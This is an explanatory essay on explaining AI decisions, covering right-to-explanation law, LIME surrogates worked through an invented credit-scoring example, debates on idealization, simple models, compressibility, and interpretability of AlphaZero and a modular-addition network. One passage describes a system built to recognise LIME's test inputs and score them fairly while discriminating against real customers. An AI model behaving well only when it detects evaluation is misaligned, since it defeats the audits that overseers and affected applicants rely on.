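The right exists mainly so that people can give their view of a decision and contest it, and "equal weighting" did little to help CK do either. She needed to know why the operator had refused her rather than accepted her, and the equal weighting presumably applied to the customers it accepted too. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) quotes a similar example from the philosopher Peter Lipton. When Lipton asked his three-year-old son why he had thrown his food on the floor, the boy said he was full. This explained why he hadn't eaten the food, but Lipton wanted to know why he had thrown it rather than leaving it on his plate.

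The judgment never mentions neural networks. The same duty applies whether a score comes from a network with millions of weights or from a table of points that a clerk could add up.

The company had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company that claims this must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in each case. An Austrian law that generally ruled out access to trade secrets was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. This matters because someone outside the company must be able to check whether the explanation it gives a customer matches its actual calculation.

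Article 86 of a newer law, the EU's AI Act, gives people another right to an explanation. A person affected by a decision can ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies that predates the Act's recent amendment, this right also covers decisions involving a human, while the GDPR's article on automated decisions covers only fully automated ones. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the industry federation Leaseurope notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

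It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amending law had just postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3 as postponed until 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scorers. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have applied since August. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so a lender could argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027. This doesn't affect CK's right under the GDPR.

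### How LIME explains a score

Now suppose a phone company does use a neural network to score its customers. Its staff can't get an explanation by reading the network's weights, so they might fit a *surrogate model*, a simpler model that imitates the network, and read that instead.

A well-known program for doing this is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. LIME builds a new surrogate for each decision, and the surrogate only has to imitate the network for applicants similar to the one in question. LIME sends inputs to the network and records the outputs, without looking inside the network.

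Ines, an invented applicant, earns €1,800 a month, owes €3,000 and has lived at her address for two years. The network gives her a score of 44, and the company accepts only applicants who score 50 or more.

LIME first makes up applicants who differ a little from Ines and gets the network's score for each. It then gives more weight to the applicants who resemble her more. Here, a step is a difference of €100 of income, €100 of debt or one year. Applicants one step away from Ines get a weight of 1, and applicants four steps away get 1/16.

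| Monthly income | Debt | Years at address | Network's score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1,800 (Ines) | €3,000 | 2 | 44 | 1 |
| €1,700 | €3,000 | 2 | 42 | 1 |
| €1,900 | €3,000 | 2 | 46 | 1 |
| €1,400 | €3,000 | 2 | 36 | 1/16 |
| €2,200 | €3,000 | 2 | 48 | 1/16 |
| €1,800 | €2,900 | 2 | 45 | 1 |
| €1,800 | €3,100 | 2 | 43 | 1 |
| €1,800 | €3,000 | 1 | 42 | 1 |
| €1,800 | €3,000 | 3 | 46 | 1 |

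Next, LIME fits a linear model, which adds up a fixed number of points for each step:

surrogate score = b₀ + b₁ × (steps of income) + b₂ × (steps of debt) + b₃ × (steps of years)

The steps are counted from Ines's own data. LIME chooses the four numbers b₀ to b₃ that minimize the weighted sum of squared errors. To calculate this sum, it takes the difference between the surrogate's score and the network's score for each row of the table, squares it, multiplies it by the row's weight, and adds up the results.

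A real run uses many more made-up applicants and changes several features at once, so it needs a computer. In this table only one feature changes at a time, and the steps up match the steps down, so we can work out each coefficient by hand. For income, the applicants one step away differ by 46 − 42 = 4 points, and those four steps away differ by 48 − 36 = 12 points. This gives

b₁ = (1 × 1 × 4 + 1/16 × 4 × 12) / (1 × (1² + 1²) + 1/16 × (4² + 4²)) = (4 + 3) / (2 + 2) = 1.75

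The same method gives −1 for debt and 2 for years, and b₀ is 43.96, very close to Ines's real score. The company can now write to her that each extra €100 of income adds about 1.75 points to her score, each extra €100 of debt subtracts 1, and each extra year at her address adds 2.

Ines is six points short, and the letter lists ways to make them up. If she pays off €700 of debt, the surrogate predicts a score of about 51. This advice is good, because the network would also give her 51. If she instead finds a job that pays €400 more, the surrogate again predicts about 51, but the network would give her 48 and the company would refuse her again. The table included the correct answer, but with only a sixteenth of the weight.

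A second applicant, Viktor, earns €3,000, owes €400 and has lived at his address for a year. The network gives him a score of 48, so the company refuses him too. Ines's surrogate would give him 89. If he reads her letter and pays off his €400, expecting to gain 4 points, the network's score for him falls to 36. Borrowing another €100 instead would raise it to 51.

The invented network starts each score at −6 and adds 2 points for each year at the address. It also adds 2 points for each €100 of income up to €2,000, and nothing for income above that. Debt adds 3 points for each €100 up to €1,000, since someone repaying a small loan is building a record of repayment, but each €100 of debt beyond that takes off 1 point. Ines owes more than €1,000 and Viktor owes less, so a little more debt would lower her score and raise his.

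Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) explain in *Justifiability and AI* that this kind of failure occurs because a straight line that lies close to a curve at one point can't stay close to it everywhere. LIME would give Viktor his own surrogate, with a coefficient of 3 for debt and 0 for income, and it would be right near his data. But a customer who receives such a letter could easily mistake one applicant's coefficients for the company's policy, because "debt lowers your score" sounds like a policy.

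### The rationalization objection

People rationalize when they give a respectable reason for something they did for a different reason. In 2021, Babic, Cohen and two colleagues accused methods such as LIME of something similar, and called the advantage they seem to offer "fool's gold". Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, sets out what he considers the best version of the argument:

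1. The surrogate doesn't compute the same function as the network.
2. The surrogate sometimes predicts a different output.
3. An explanation with both of these features probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. So surrogates don't provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises, and Ines's case illustrates both. Her surrogate contains no €2,000 ceiling, and it wrongly predicts that the better-paid job would get her a contract. These faults are built into the method. If a simple surrogate matched the network on every input, the company could use it instead of the network.

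The first premise applies to surrogates but not to every short description of a network. A surrogate is built only to match the network's outputs, and only for cases similar to one applicant's. A summary of the network's own algorithm can be incomplete or mistaken, but it is meant to describe the calculation the network performs.

This may also be a legal problem, because the Court of Justice asked for the procedure "actually applied", and the phone company never applied Ines's surrogate to anyone. The judges didn't discuss surrogates, but following their suggestion, the company could tell Ines that the network would have accepted her if her debts had been €2,400. This avoids the problem because it is true and requires no second model.

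Buijsman explains that such a statement lacks a generalisation, because it gives only one alternative case. On the philosopher James Woodward's account, a causal explanation needs a generalisation about how the outcome would change if the cause changed, and better explanations let people answer more of these "what if" questions. From the sentence about €2,400, Ines can't tell whether a higher income would help, or whether €2,500 of debt would be low enough if she stayed at her address for another year. (By the network's rule, it would.) She could answer all of these questions from LIME's coefficients, but some of her answers would be wrong. The company has to choose between telling her one thing that is certainly true and giving her a general rule that may mislead her.

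The philosophers Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma have raised a broader doubt. We use an explanation program because we can't see how the network works, but then we need grounds to believe that program, and if these come from another program, we need grounds to believe that one too. Buijsman sees no reason why this must go on forever, since we know exactly how LIME fits its line. It is less clear whether the line represents the network well, which he regards as a real difficulty for linear surrogates. Part of this difficulty is easy to address, because anyone with access to the network can compare the surrogate's predictions with the network's scores. One query would have shown the company that its advice about the better-paid job was wrong.

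### Useful falsehoods in science

Fleisher rejects premise 3. Scientists often use models that misdescribe how something works and sometimes predict it wrongly, and they still gain understanding from them. One of his examples is the ideal gas law,

PV = nRT

which relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to its amount n and temperature T, where R is a constant. The law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and didn't attract one another, which isn't true of any gas. The van der Waals equation corrects for this and is more accurate. For one mole of carbon dioxide (44 grams) at 27 °C in a 25-litre tank, the two equations differ by less than half a percent. In a half-litre bottle, the ideal gas law gives about 49 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation about 39. Someone who learns only the simple law still understands something about gases that they didn't understand before.

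Biologists' models can be further from the truth. Vampire bats must feed every night, and a bat that has fed will regurgitate blood for one that hasn't. To explain how this sharing could have evolved, biologists model it as a repeated game between two players in an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Real bats don't live like this, but the model isolates a real pattern in which bats that share with other sharers do better in the long run.

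Fleisher calls deliberate falsehoods of this kind *idealizations* and argues that the ones in LIME are similar. They make the explanation simple enough to grasp. They set the effect of unimportant features to zero, so the reader knows to ignore those features. They also direct attention to the patterns people care about, such as the effect of small changes an applicant could realistically make.

He also describes a case in which LIME worked well. A network could tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but LIME showed that it was relying on the snow in the background, because the wolves in its training photographs had mostly stood in snow. The developers only needed to know that the network was using the snow, so a rough linear model was good enough, even if its coefficient for snow was inexact. But Ines has to decide whether to change jobs or pay off a loan, and she could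 lose months to an error that wouldn't have mattered to the developers.

### When the comparison with science holds

Fleisher seems right that a surrogate can provide understanding even though it is strictly false. But whether a particular surrogate does so depends on conditions that the gas law meets and Ines's letter doesn't.

One condition is that people know where the model stops working. Physicists know roughly at what pressures the ideal gas law becomes unreliable. Ines's letter doesn't mention that extra income stops counting at €2,000, and LIME's coefficients don't show it. A company could find the limit with a few more queries and include it in the letter.

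The reader also has to recognise the falsehood. Fleisher says that setting an effect to zero works as a signal because any competent user of the model will see that the zero isn't meant literally. Physicists know that molecules attract one another, so they won't be misled by a model that sets the attraction to zero. But a refused customer who sees "income: no effect" on a chart has no such background and will probably believe it.

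The simpler model must also be well supported by evidence, and Fleisher admits that many current explanations are not. LIME and a rival method, SHAP, sometimes disagree about which features mattered most to the same decision. SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a joint cost, which Babic and colleagues illustrate with a shared taxi. If Alice books first, the ride costs $10 and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books first, it costs $15 and adding Alice costs $5. Alice should pay the average of her two amounts, $7.50, and Bob the average of his, $12.50. SHAP treats the features of an application like the passengers and divides the score among them. This is a reasonable way to analyze a score, but LIME measures the effect of small changes instead, so the answers can differ without either program having made an error. A customer who receives only one of the two lists won't know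 that the other method could have given a different one.

Fleisher also notes that some of these methods can be deliberately manipulated. LIME tests a network on made-up applicants, some of whom look unlike any real person. A dishonest lender could build a system that recognises these applicants and scores them fairly while discriminating against real customers. The gas law doesn't have this problem, because gases don't behave differently when someone is testing it.

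The last condition comes from Fleisher's account of what lenders owe applicants. He writes that if a company tells an applicant it refused her because her income was too low, her income must have driven the decision, or the company has failed to respect her right to an explanation. This is stricter than what he asks of a scientific model. A biologist who models bats as if they reproduced asexually doesn't wrong anyone. A surrogate model used to explain a refusal to an applicant can simplify how much each factor counted, but it can't substitute one factor for another.

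Companies can meet most of these conditions more easily than scientists can. A company can query its own network as often as it likes, at almost no cost, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of vampire bats with one thing changed. So the company has little excuse for sending customers coefficients it hasn't tested on the changes they are likely to make.

### Using a simple model from the start

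In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further and argues that developers should use models that people can understand from the start, such as short lists of rules, decision trees or linear models. She says that for many tasks a simple model is about as accurate as a complicated one, although many developers assume it would be less accurate.

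The rule behind Ines's score fits in a short paragraph. If the company had used it directly, it could have told Ines about the €2,000 ceiling and Viktor about the value of a small loan. The explanation would have been the procedure itself, not a surrogate that could disagree with it. It would have left nothing out, so the argument from omission would not apply. But the rule is simple because the example is invented, and we can only find out whether real credit data allow an equally simple rule by trying.

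The philosopher Scott Robbins makes a related argument against explanations in general. He argues that an explanation is useful only to someone who knows which considerations are acceptable, and that anyone who knows this could write them down as rules and do without machine learning. Buijsman replies that people can often judge a decision without being able to write rules for it. For example, we can tell whether someone drives well, but we would struggle to write a full description of how to drive. Babic and colleagues add that we may know which factors should count without knowing how much each should count. A law school might agree to consider only applicants' college grades and admission test scores, and still need data to find the best way to combine them. The school could still follow Rudin's advice, since a program can learn the weights of a simple formula from the data.

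Rudin's advice is harder to follow for tasks such as recognising images or translating text. Fleisher reports that many developers see a significant advantage in using deep networks for these tasks. Babic and colleagues also favour simple models for critical decisions, but they warn that a simple model that performs as well as a complex one can be hard to find and in some cases may not exist. A credit check that uses a few dozen named facts about a person is among the best candidates for her approach, unlike a system that reads an applicant's emails.

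### Asking whether the decision was justified

When surrogates mislead and no simple model is available, Babic and colleagues propose that we ask whether the decision is justifiable, meaning whether good enough moral reasons support it, rather than what led the model to it. In the terms used for the judge's sentence, they want normative reasons instead of motivating ones. People should do this reasoning themselves, and they can do it after the decision. They conclude that we can trust a model without understanding it as long as it is reliable and its decisions are justifiable.

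Part of their argument is that people can trust something without understanding it. Doctors still don't fully understand how paracetamol relieves pain, but people trust it because of the trials and institutions behind it. Understanding can also reduce trust, as it would if people learned that an otherwise fair system for allocating organs cut a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car.

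The paracetamol example is weaker than it looks because a drug is not a decision, as Buijsman points out in reply to a similar argument about aspirin and lithium. A doctor who prescribes aspirin may not know how it works, but she can say why she prescribed it, for instance because it has helped patients with the same symptoms. A credit scorer makes decisions, as the doctor does, so customers can reasonably expect the company that uses it to give the same kind of reason for them.

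The better analogy is with courts of appeal. Babic and colleagues want people to review automated decisions much as an American appeals judge reviews a trial judge's decision. She usually accepts the facts as the trial court found them and asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound. Even if she suspects that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, tends to favour the police, she reviews the reasons in his opinion, not his motives.

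However, a network doesn't write an opinion as a trial judge does, so someone at the company would have to compose the justification for refusing CK. That person might find respectable grounds for a refusal that the scorer had produced for a bad reason. Suppose the scorer had marked her down for her address, and she also had unpaid bills. The bills could justify refusing her, but the system would go on refusing her neighbours who pay on time. Babic and colleagues concede that evidence of a bribe would be relevant on appeal, but they treat this as an extreme exception. In automated decisions, a bad hidden cause may be common, as the example of the wolves in the snow suggests.

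Their proposal is strongest when it is applied to all the decisions together rather than to a single applicant. They imagine a queue of 100 patients waiting for kidneys. The first 50 are white, in their fifties and in poor health, and the last 50 are Black, in their twenties and in good health. Tom, who is Black, is 57th. A list of coefficients for Tom might contain nothing objectionable, but anyone who sees the whole queue will ask how it could be justified. The company could examine its refusals together in the same way, and neither a surrogate nor a full description of the network would do this for it.

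Justification still can't replace explanation for someone like CK. The Court of Justice gave her a right to know the procedure actually applied, and she needed it because the company's account didn't match what it had done. Babic and colleagues also require the model to be reliable, and a good average record is weak evidence that it is reliable for unusual applicants. Buijsman points out that software can detect when a case is unlike the training data, but not whether the model has handled that case sensibly. If Viktor is one of the few high earners with a small debt, the company may know that his case is unusual, but its staff would still have to find out how the network treats small debts to judge whether 48 is a sensible score for him.

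## Noughts and crosses and Go: how short a description of skill can be

The rule behind Ines's credit score fits in a paragraph because the example is invented. Real skills vary greatly in how briefly they can be described, and Lillicrap and Kording illustrate this with two board games.

There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, yet three rules, ordered by importance, are enough to make a player unbeatable. With so few rules, each one matters a great deal. Suppose a player follows only the two most obvious rules, which are to complete her own line if she can and otherwise to block her opponent's. Her opponent takes a corner, she takes the centre, and he takes the opposite corner. Neither of her rules applies now, so she may take a third corner. He then takes the last corner to block her, which gives him two lines that each need one more square. She can block only one of them,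 so she loses. One more rule, to take a side square in that position, would have prevented this.

A system is *compressible* if you can reproduce what it does from a much shorter description. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) treats understanding a network as finding such a description. Some networks that do simple arithmetic are small enough for researchers to describe almost completely.

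In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory. Nobody knows a short list of rules for playing it well or a compact way to state how good a position is. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that there are about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably probable games, assuming 800 moves with 100 options each. Singling out one of them would take about 5,300 yes-or-no questions, compared with 18 for a game of noughts and crosses.

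The number of games can't be the whole explanation. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last match wins. With large enough heaps, Nim has more possible games than Go. But the strategy for winning from any winnable position fits in one sentence: the player writes the heap sizes in binary, one above the other, and leaves an even number of ones in every column.

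Lillicrap and Kording's more important claim is that the rules of good Go are "heavy tailed", which means that after any small number of rules, the remaining ones still carry a lot of information about how to play better. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each rule in a game is worth half as much as the one before, the first three give a player 87.5% of the available skill. But if a game has a million rules, and the second is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, the first three give only 13% of the skill and the first thousand give 52%. This would explain why people have tried for so long, and largely failed, to distil Go into instruction books. It also supports the argument from omission, because in a game like this the omitted rules never become negligible.

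### Why the training recipe is easier to understand

Lillicrap and Kording think skilled networks are hard to compress because most of the information in them comes from the world, which is irregular. In their example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that the ones in a famous song are red. No general principle connects these facts, so a person or a network has to learn each one separately. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of objects and know many such facts about each. By contrast, Lillicrap and Kording expect scientists to build good models of the reflex that keeps your gaze steady while your head moves, because it deals with a simple part of the world.

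The program that trains a network can stay short because the data supply the irregular details. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, at least for now, we understand networks best through how they learn. They recommend that neuroscientists, too, ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. They allow that somebody may find a compact language for describing trained networks, but to pass their test, it would have to let people write a powerful network without training it.

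Their explanation fits photographs better than it fits Go. The rules of Go are short, and playing it requires no knowledge of objects such as balloons. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays chess and Go, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of the game, the training program and the random numbers used in training therefore determine its weights. Together they form a fairly short and complete description of the network, since anyone who repeated the training exactly would get the same weights. But this description would hardly help anyone understand why the network prefers one move to another, because they would have to carry out the whole training to find out. Go seems hard to summarise because getting from the rules to a good move takes so much calculation.

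People also can't usually learn what they want to know about a particular network from its training recipe. The recipe can reveal general tendencies, such as GPT-4's greater accuracy when the right count is 30 instead of 29. But Ines could read every line of the phone company's training code and still not know whether a better-paid job would get her a contract. And two networks trained on the same photographs of stop signs may have learned to respond to different things.

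### A kilobyte about a terabyte

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott apply a similar argument to modern language models in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). The weights of today's advanced models take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. A terabyte is a billion kilobytes, so the explanation would have to be a billion times smaller than the model, like a one-paragraph summary of a million long novels.

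They argue that if such a summary were possible, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem ages ago.

Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that researchers can compress a model greatly by identifying its main features, but they worry that this leaves out rare cases. Much of a model's complexity handles situations where no simple rule gives the right answer, and the risks often arise there. A summary of a self-driving car's vision system might be right about nearly every pedestrian but wrong about a man carrying a mattress across a motorway at night. They cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that looking for explanations encourages people to search for general patterns and can make them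 overlook exceptions.

The ratio of a billion to one is less informative than it looks, because a file's size doesn't measure how much information it contains. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, give the example of the digits 01 repeated a million times. The text is two million characters long, but one line of code can print it. Networks also contain some redundancy. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves report that models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers.

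Even after correcting for redundancy, a complete summary is probably impossible. If only a thousandth of a terabyte mattered, a gigabyte would remain, which is a million times more than fits in a kilobyte. Lillicrap and Kording report that networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, can't easily be shrunk below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. At four bytes each, that is 400 kilobytes, and people can't read the shrunken networks either.

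Mathematicians have a better measure than file size, called *Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the length of the shortest program that produces something. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any description simpler than a model, by this measure, must disagree with it on at least one input. A simpler description that agreed with the model on every input would be a program that does what the model does but is shorter than the shortest such program, which is impossible. The proof doesn't show how many inputs they disagree on, or whether any of them matter.

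Suzuki and Wang prove a related result that includes the model's performance. Leaving out some small terms, it is

average surprise + length of the explanation ≥ average complexity of the correct outputs

A good model has low surprise, meaning that it gives a high probability to the correct output. The complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the input. An explanation is completely faithful if a computer could calculate the model's output probabilities from it to any desired precision. So a completely faithful explanation of a model that does a complex task well has to be long.

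The inequality is a weak constraint for board games or credit checks. A Go move takes only a few characters to write down, so the shortest program that produces it can't be much longer than that. Even for a whole game, a short program with unlimited time could find the best moves by trying every continuation. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that they didn't account for running time. Their result is more relevant to systems with long outputs, such as essays and pictures. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for a given use. They leave it to later work to determine how faithful such a short explanation can be.

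Particular questions about a system can have short, true answers even when the system has no short complete description. A chess program that always chooses from a list of legal moves never makes an illegal one, however large its network is and however strange the position. Likewise, a customer who asks whether a credit network uses her address needs only a yes or a no. Lillicrap and Kording's test, being able to write the network by hand, is much stricter than most people need.

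Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is more convincing for questions such as "Will this model ever help someone make a poison?" One example is enough to show that it will, but showing that it won't requires knowing something about every possible input, and any of a million small rules might contain the exception. A summary can miss such exceptions, and researchers have measured this kind of failure even in a small network that checks whether brackets match.

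They recommend studying models from the top down, looking at patterns of activity across many units instead of tracing individual parts. They report using such patterns to make models more honest and harder to attack. This may well be useful, but a description of a few broad patterns is also tiny compared with a terabyte, so if short descriptions lose the rare cases, this one does too.

### Why a network is not like a gas

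A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and nobody could list what each of them is doing. But a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure, are enough to predict how the air will respond to being heated or squeezed. Many neuroscientists hope for a similarly short and accurate description of the brain, at a level between single cells and behaviour.

Lillicrap and Kording think the analogy breaks down for complicated tasks. The differences between atoms in a gas average out because the atoms are interchangeable and collisions soon erase the effects of what happened to them earlier. But each cell in a brain may be unique, and its memory may effectively go back to the animal's birth. The same seems true of a trained network. Swapping two identical molecules would leave the pressure of a gas unchanged, whereas swapping the incoming weights of two units in a network would usually change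 its outputs. And the average activation of all the units would reveal almost nothing about whether a photograph shows a cat.

This is a good reason not to expect a short description of a network just because a gas has one. But averaging isn't the only way to get a short description. The wheels of the shop till aren't exchangeable either, yet "it carries the 1" correctly summarises what a train of them does, because somebody arranged them to do that together. Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether training arranges its units in a similar way. Lillicrap and Kording themselves accept that a rough model of how the brain controls eye movements might help to predict those movements.

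### Predicting a system without running it

An astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without waiting to see. A system is *computationally irreducible* if it has no such shortcut and the only way to learn its future state is to let it run. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 forum post, argues that advanced AI systems will probably be like this when they interact with a complicated environment. If so, the most efficient way to predict what a system will do is to run it in that exact environment, and studying its internal parts offers no reliable shortcut.

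The post takes the idea from the ecologist Brian Beckage and his colleagues, who apply it to ecosystems. They note that people can often explain afterwards, step by step, why an ecosystem changed, but still be unable to predict the next change. Rough predictions may still be possible. Ecologists can predict the overall mix of trees in a forest fairly well, even if nobody can tell which species will fill a particular gap.

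Several readers objected that rough predictions are what people want from a summary. One pointed out that nobody can predict AlphaZero's moves without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, if we looked inside a chess network and found that it searches through possible continuations and gives high values to positions where it is clearly winning, we could guess that it plays well before seeing it play a game.

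Another reader replied that the argument would also rule out predicting people, who are at least as complicated as any network, yet we often predict them successfully from their goals, habits and knowledge. A third objected to dividing systems into reducible and irreducible ones, because predictability comes in degrees. On unfamiliar cases, simplified models work poorly in ecology and quite well in chemistry, and it is hard to know in advance which field the study of networks will resemble.

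The post's author agreed with much of this, but doubted that predictions based on a system's internal parts would still hold in an unfamiliar environment. This doubt is reasonable, and it applies to the chess example. The prediction "It will win" depends on the network's values being right. If the network misjudged some unusual kind of position, an opponent who knew about it could win, and we couldn't foresee this from the short description. But another reader pointed out that running a system to find out whether it would do harm given the chance is dangerous.

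### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Whether people can learn from looking inside a complex network depends partly on whether it uses ideas they can understand. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) states the usual hope that the regularities a model uses to do a task often match concepts people use to understand it. Some evidence for this comes from chess. AlphaZero never saw a human game, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be estimated accurately from its activations.

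The best evidence against the sceptics comes from an attempt to teach people concepts they didn't already have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts inside the network and taught them to four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

They began with positions in which a stronger and a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero preferred different moves. AlphaZero chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations, so for each position they could compare the continuation it chose with worse ones it had considered. They defined a concept as a list of numbers, v, with one number for each unit in a layer. The concept's score in a position is

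v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + v₃z₃ + …

where z₁, z₂ and so on are the units' activations. If the concept motivates the plan, its score should be higher throughout the chosen continuation than in the rejected ones. Suppose three units have activations of 5, 2 and 4 after the chosen move and 3, 2 and 6 after the rejected one. Then v = (1, 0, 0) gives scores of 5 and 3, as required. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the score should be lower instead. Among the lists that met these conditions, a program looked for one whose numbers were as small as possible in total, ignoring minus signs, which tends to set most of them to zero.

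This produced many candidates, so the researchers filtered them twice. First they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the finished program in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. It improved more than it did when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which suggests the concepts contained something specific to learn. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second removed 27.1% of the rest, because AlphaZero's games did not represent them consistently better than human games did.

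Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
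| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Of the 13 concepts, results improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This detour, which looks like a waste of time, drew the pawn forward and weakened the black king's defences, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would have lost the game without that pawn move. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the training and two afterwards.

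So human experts can learn some of what a very strong network has learned, even where it contradicts their usual principles of play. But the study tested only four grandmasters, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves, although the researchers think such experienced players are less prone to this. A second group of grandmasters, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, would have helped settle the question, but the researchers made that comparison only with the student networks.

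The grandmasters also learned without a summary, because the method doesn't produce a description of a concept or even a name for it. When the researchers tried to put the bishop puzzle's concept into words, they wrote that it seems to use tactics that exploit the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes. That could describe much of good chess, and they admit that their explanations may miss some of the depth. The experiment is therefore evidence that people can learn such a network's concepts, but little evidence that a short description could teach them.

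The grandmasters did not learn AlphaZero's algorithm either. They got better at predicting its moves in one kind of position, but still missed more than half of them. Even a correct answer shows only that the grandmaster and the program chose the same move, not that they reached it in the same way.

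## Addition on a clock face: a small network whose algorithm was written down

A shop that opens at 9 o'clock and closes five hours later closes at 2. This is *modular addition*, in which you add two numbers as usual but start again from the beginning whenever the total passes a fixed number, here 12. Researchers have written down how a small network does sums of this kind, in a few lines of school trigonometry. Nobody has done the same for how AlphaZero chooses its moves. The small network is therefore a favorable test of whether a summary can make a network understandable.

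In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112, starting again from 0 after 112. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest.

The network soon got every training sum right but failed on most of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it began to get nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this kind of late improvement *grokking*. The network couldn't have memorised almost 9,000 answers it had never seen, so it must have learned a method for working them out.

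### Adding numbers by adding angles

The method is easiest to follow on an ordinary clock, where each hour is 30° further round than the one before. To add 9 and 5, the method converts them to angles, 270° and 150°, and adds those. The sum is 420°, which is a full turn of 360° plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2.

The network stores each angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine, which give the position of a point on a circle. It then combines the two points using these rules:

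cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 9 and 5, the first rule gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°.

Finally, the network scores every candidate answer c:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the numbers to add and w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, 30° on the clock. For c = 2, the score is the cosine of 30° × 12 = 360°, which is 1, the highest possible. The neighbouring answers 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1. The network's answer is the candidate with the highest score.

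With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only about 3° apart, so a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998. The network avoids this problem by using five circles and adding up each candidate's scores from all of them. Each number stands 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places past the one before, depending on the circle.

Suppose a candidate is wrong by 8. On the circle with steps of 14, it is 112 places from the right answer, one short of a full turn, so it scores 0.998. But on the circle with steps of 35, it lands almost opposite the right answer and scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, the right answer totals 5 and this candidate totals 1.4.

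### How well the summary fits

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activations throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. They then compared their formula with the network's scores, about 1.4 million in all, one for each candidate answer to each sum. A weighted total of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in these scores. Of the 512 units in the network's middle layer, 433 closely followed the pattern of a single circle.

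A pattern could be present in a network without the network using it, so Nanda and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the network. Deleting any one circle's waves from the network's scores raised its error sharply, while deleting everything except the five circles' waves lowered its error by 70%. Replacing those 433 units with formulas raised the error by only 3% and didn't change how many sums the network got right.

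This is a good reply to the argument from omission, at least for this network. The summary leaves out some of what the network computes, but the omitted part makes the network slightly worse at adding. The formula is an idealization, like the gas law, because it describes a slightly better adder than the real network.

The summary also helped the researchers find a gradual change during training that didn't show in the network's answers. They measured how much each earlier version of the network relied on the five circles, and found that it had been building up its method from about 1,400 passes onwards, while its results on new sums hardly improved. The sudden improvement came later, as training removed the memorised answers. But the researchers knew which five circles to measure only because they had already analysed the finished network, and they say they still can't predict when such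 a jump will happen.

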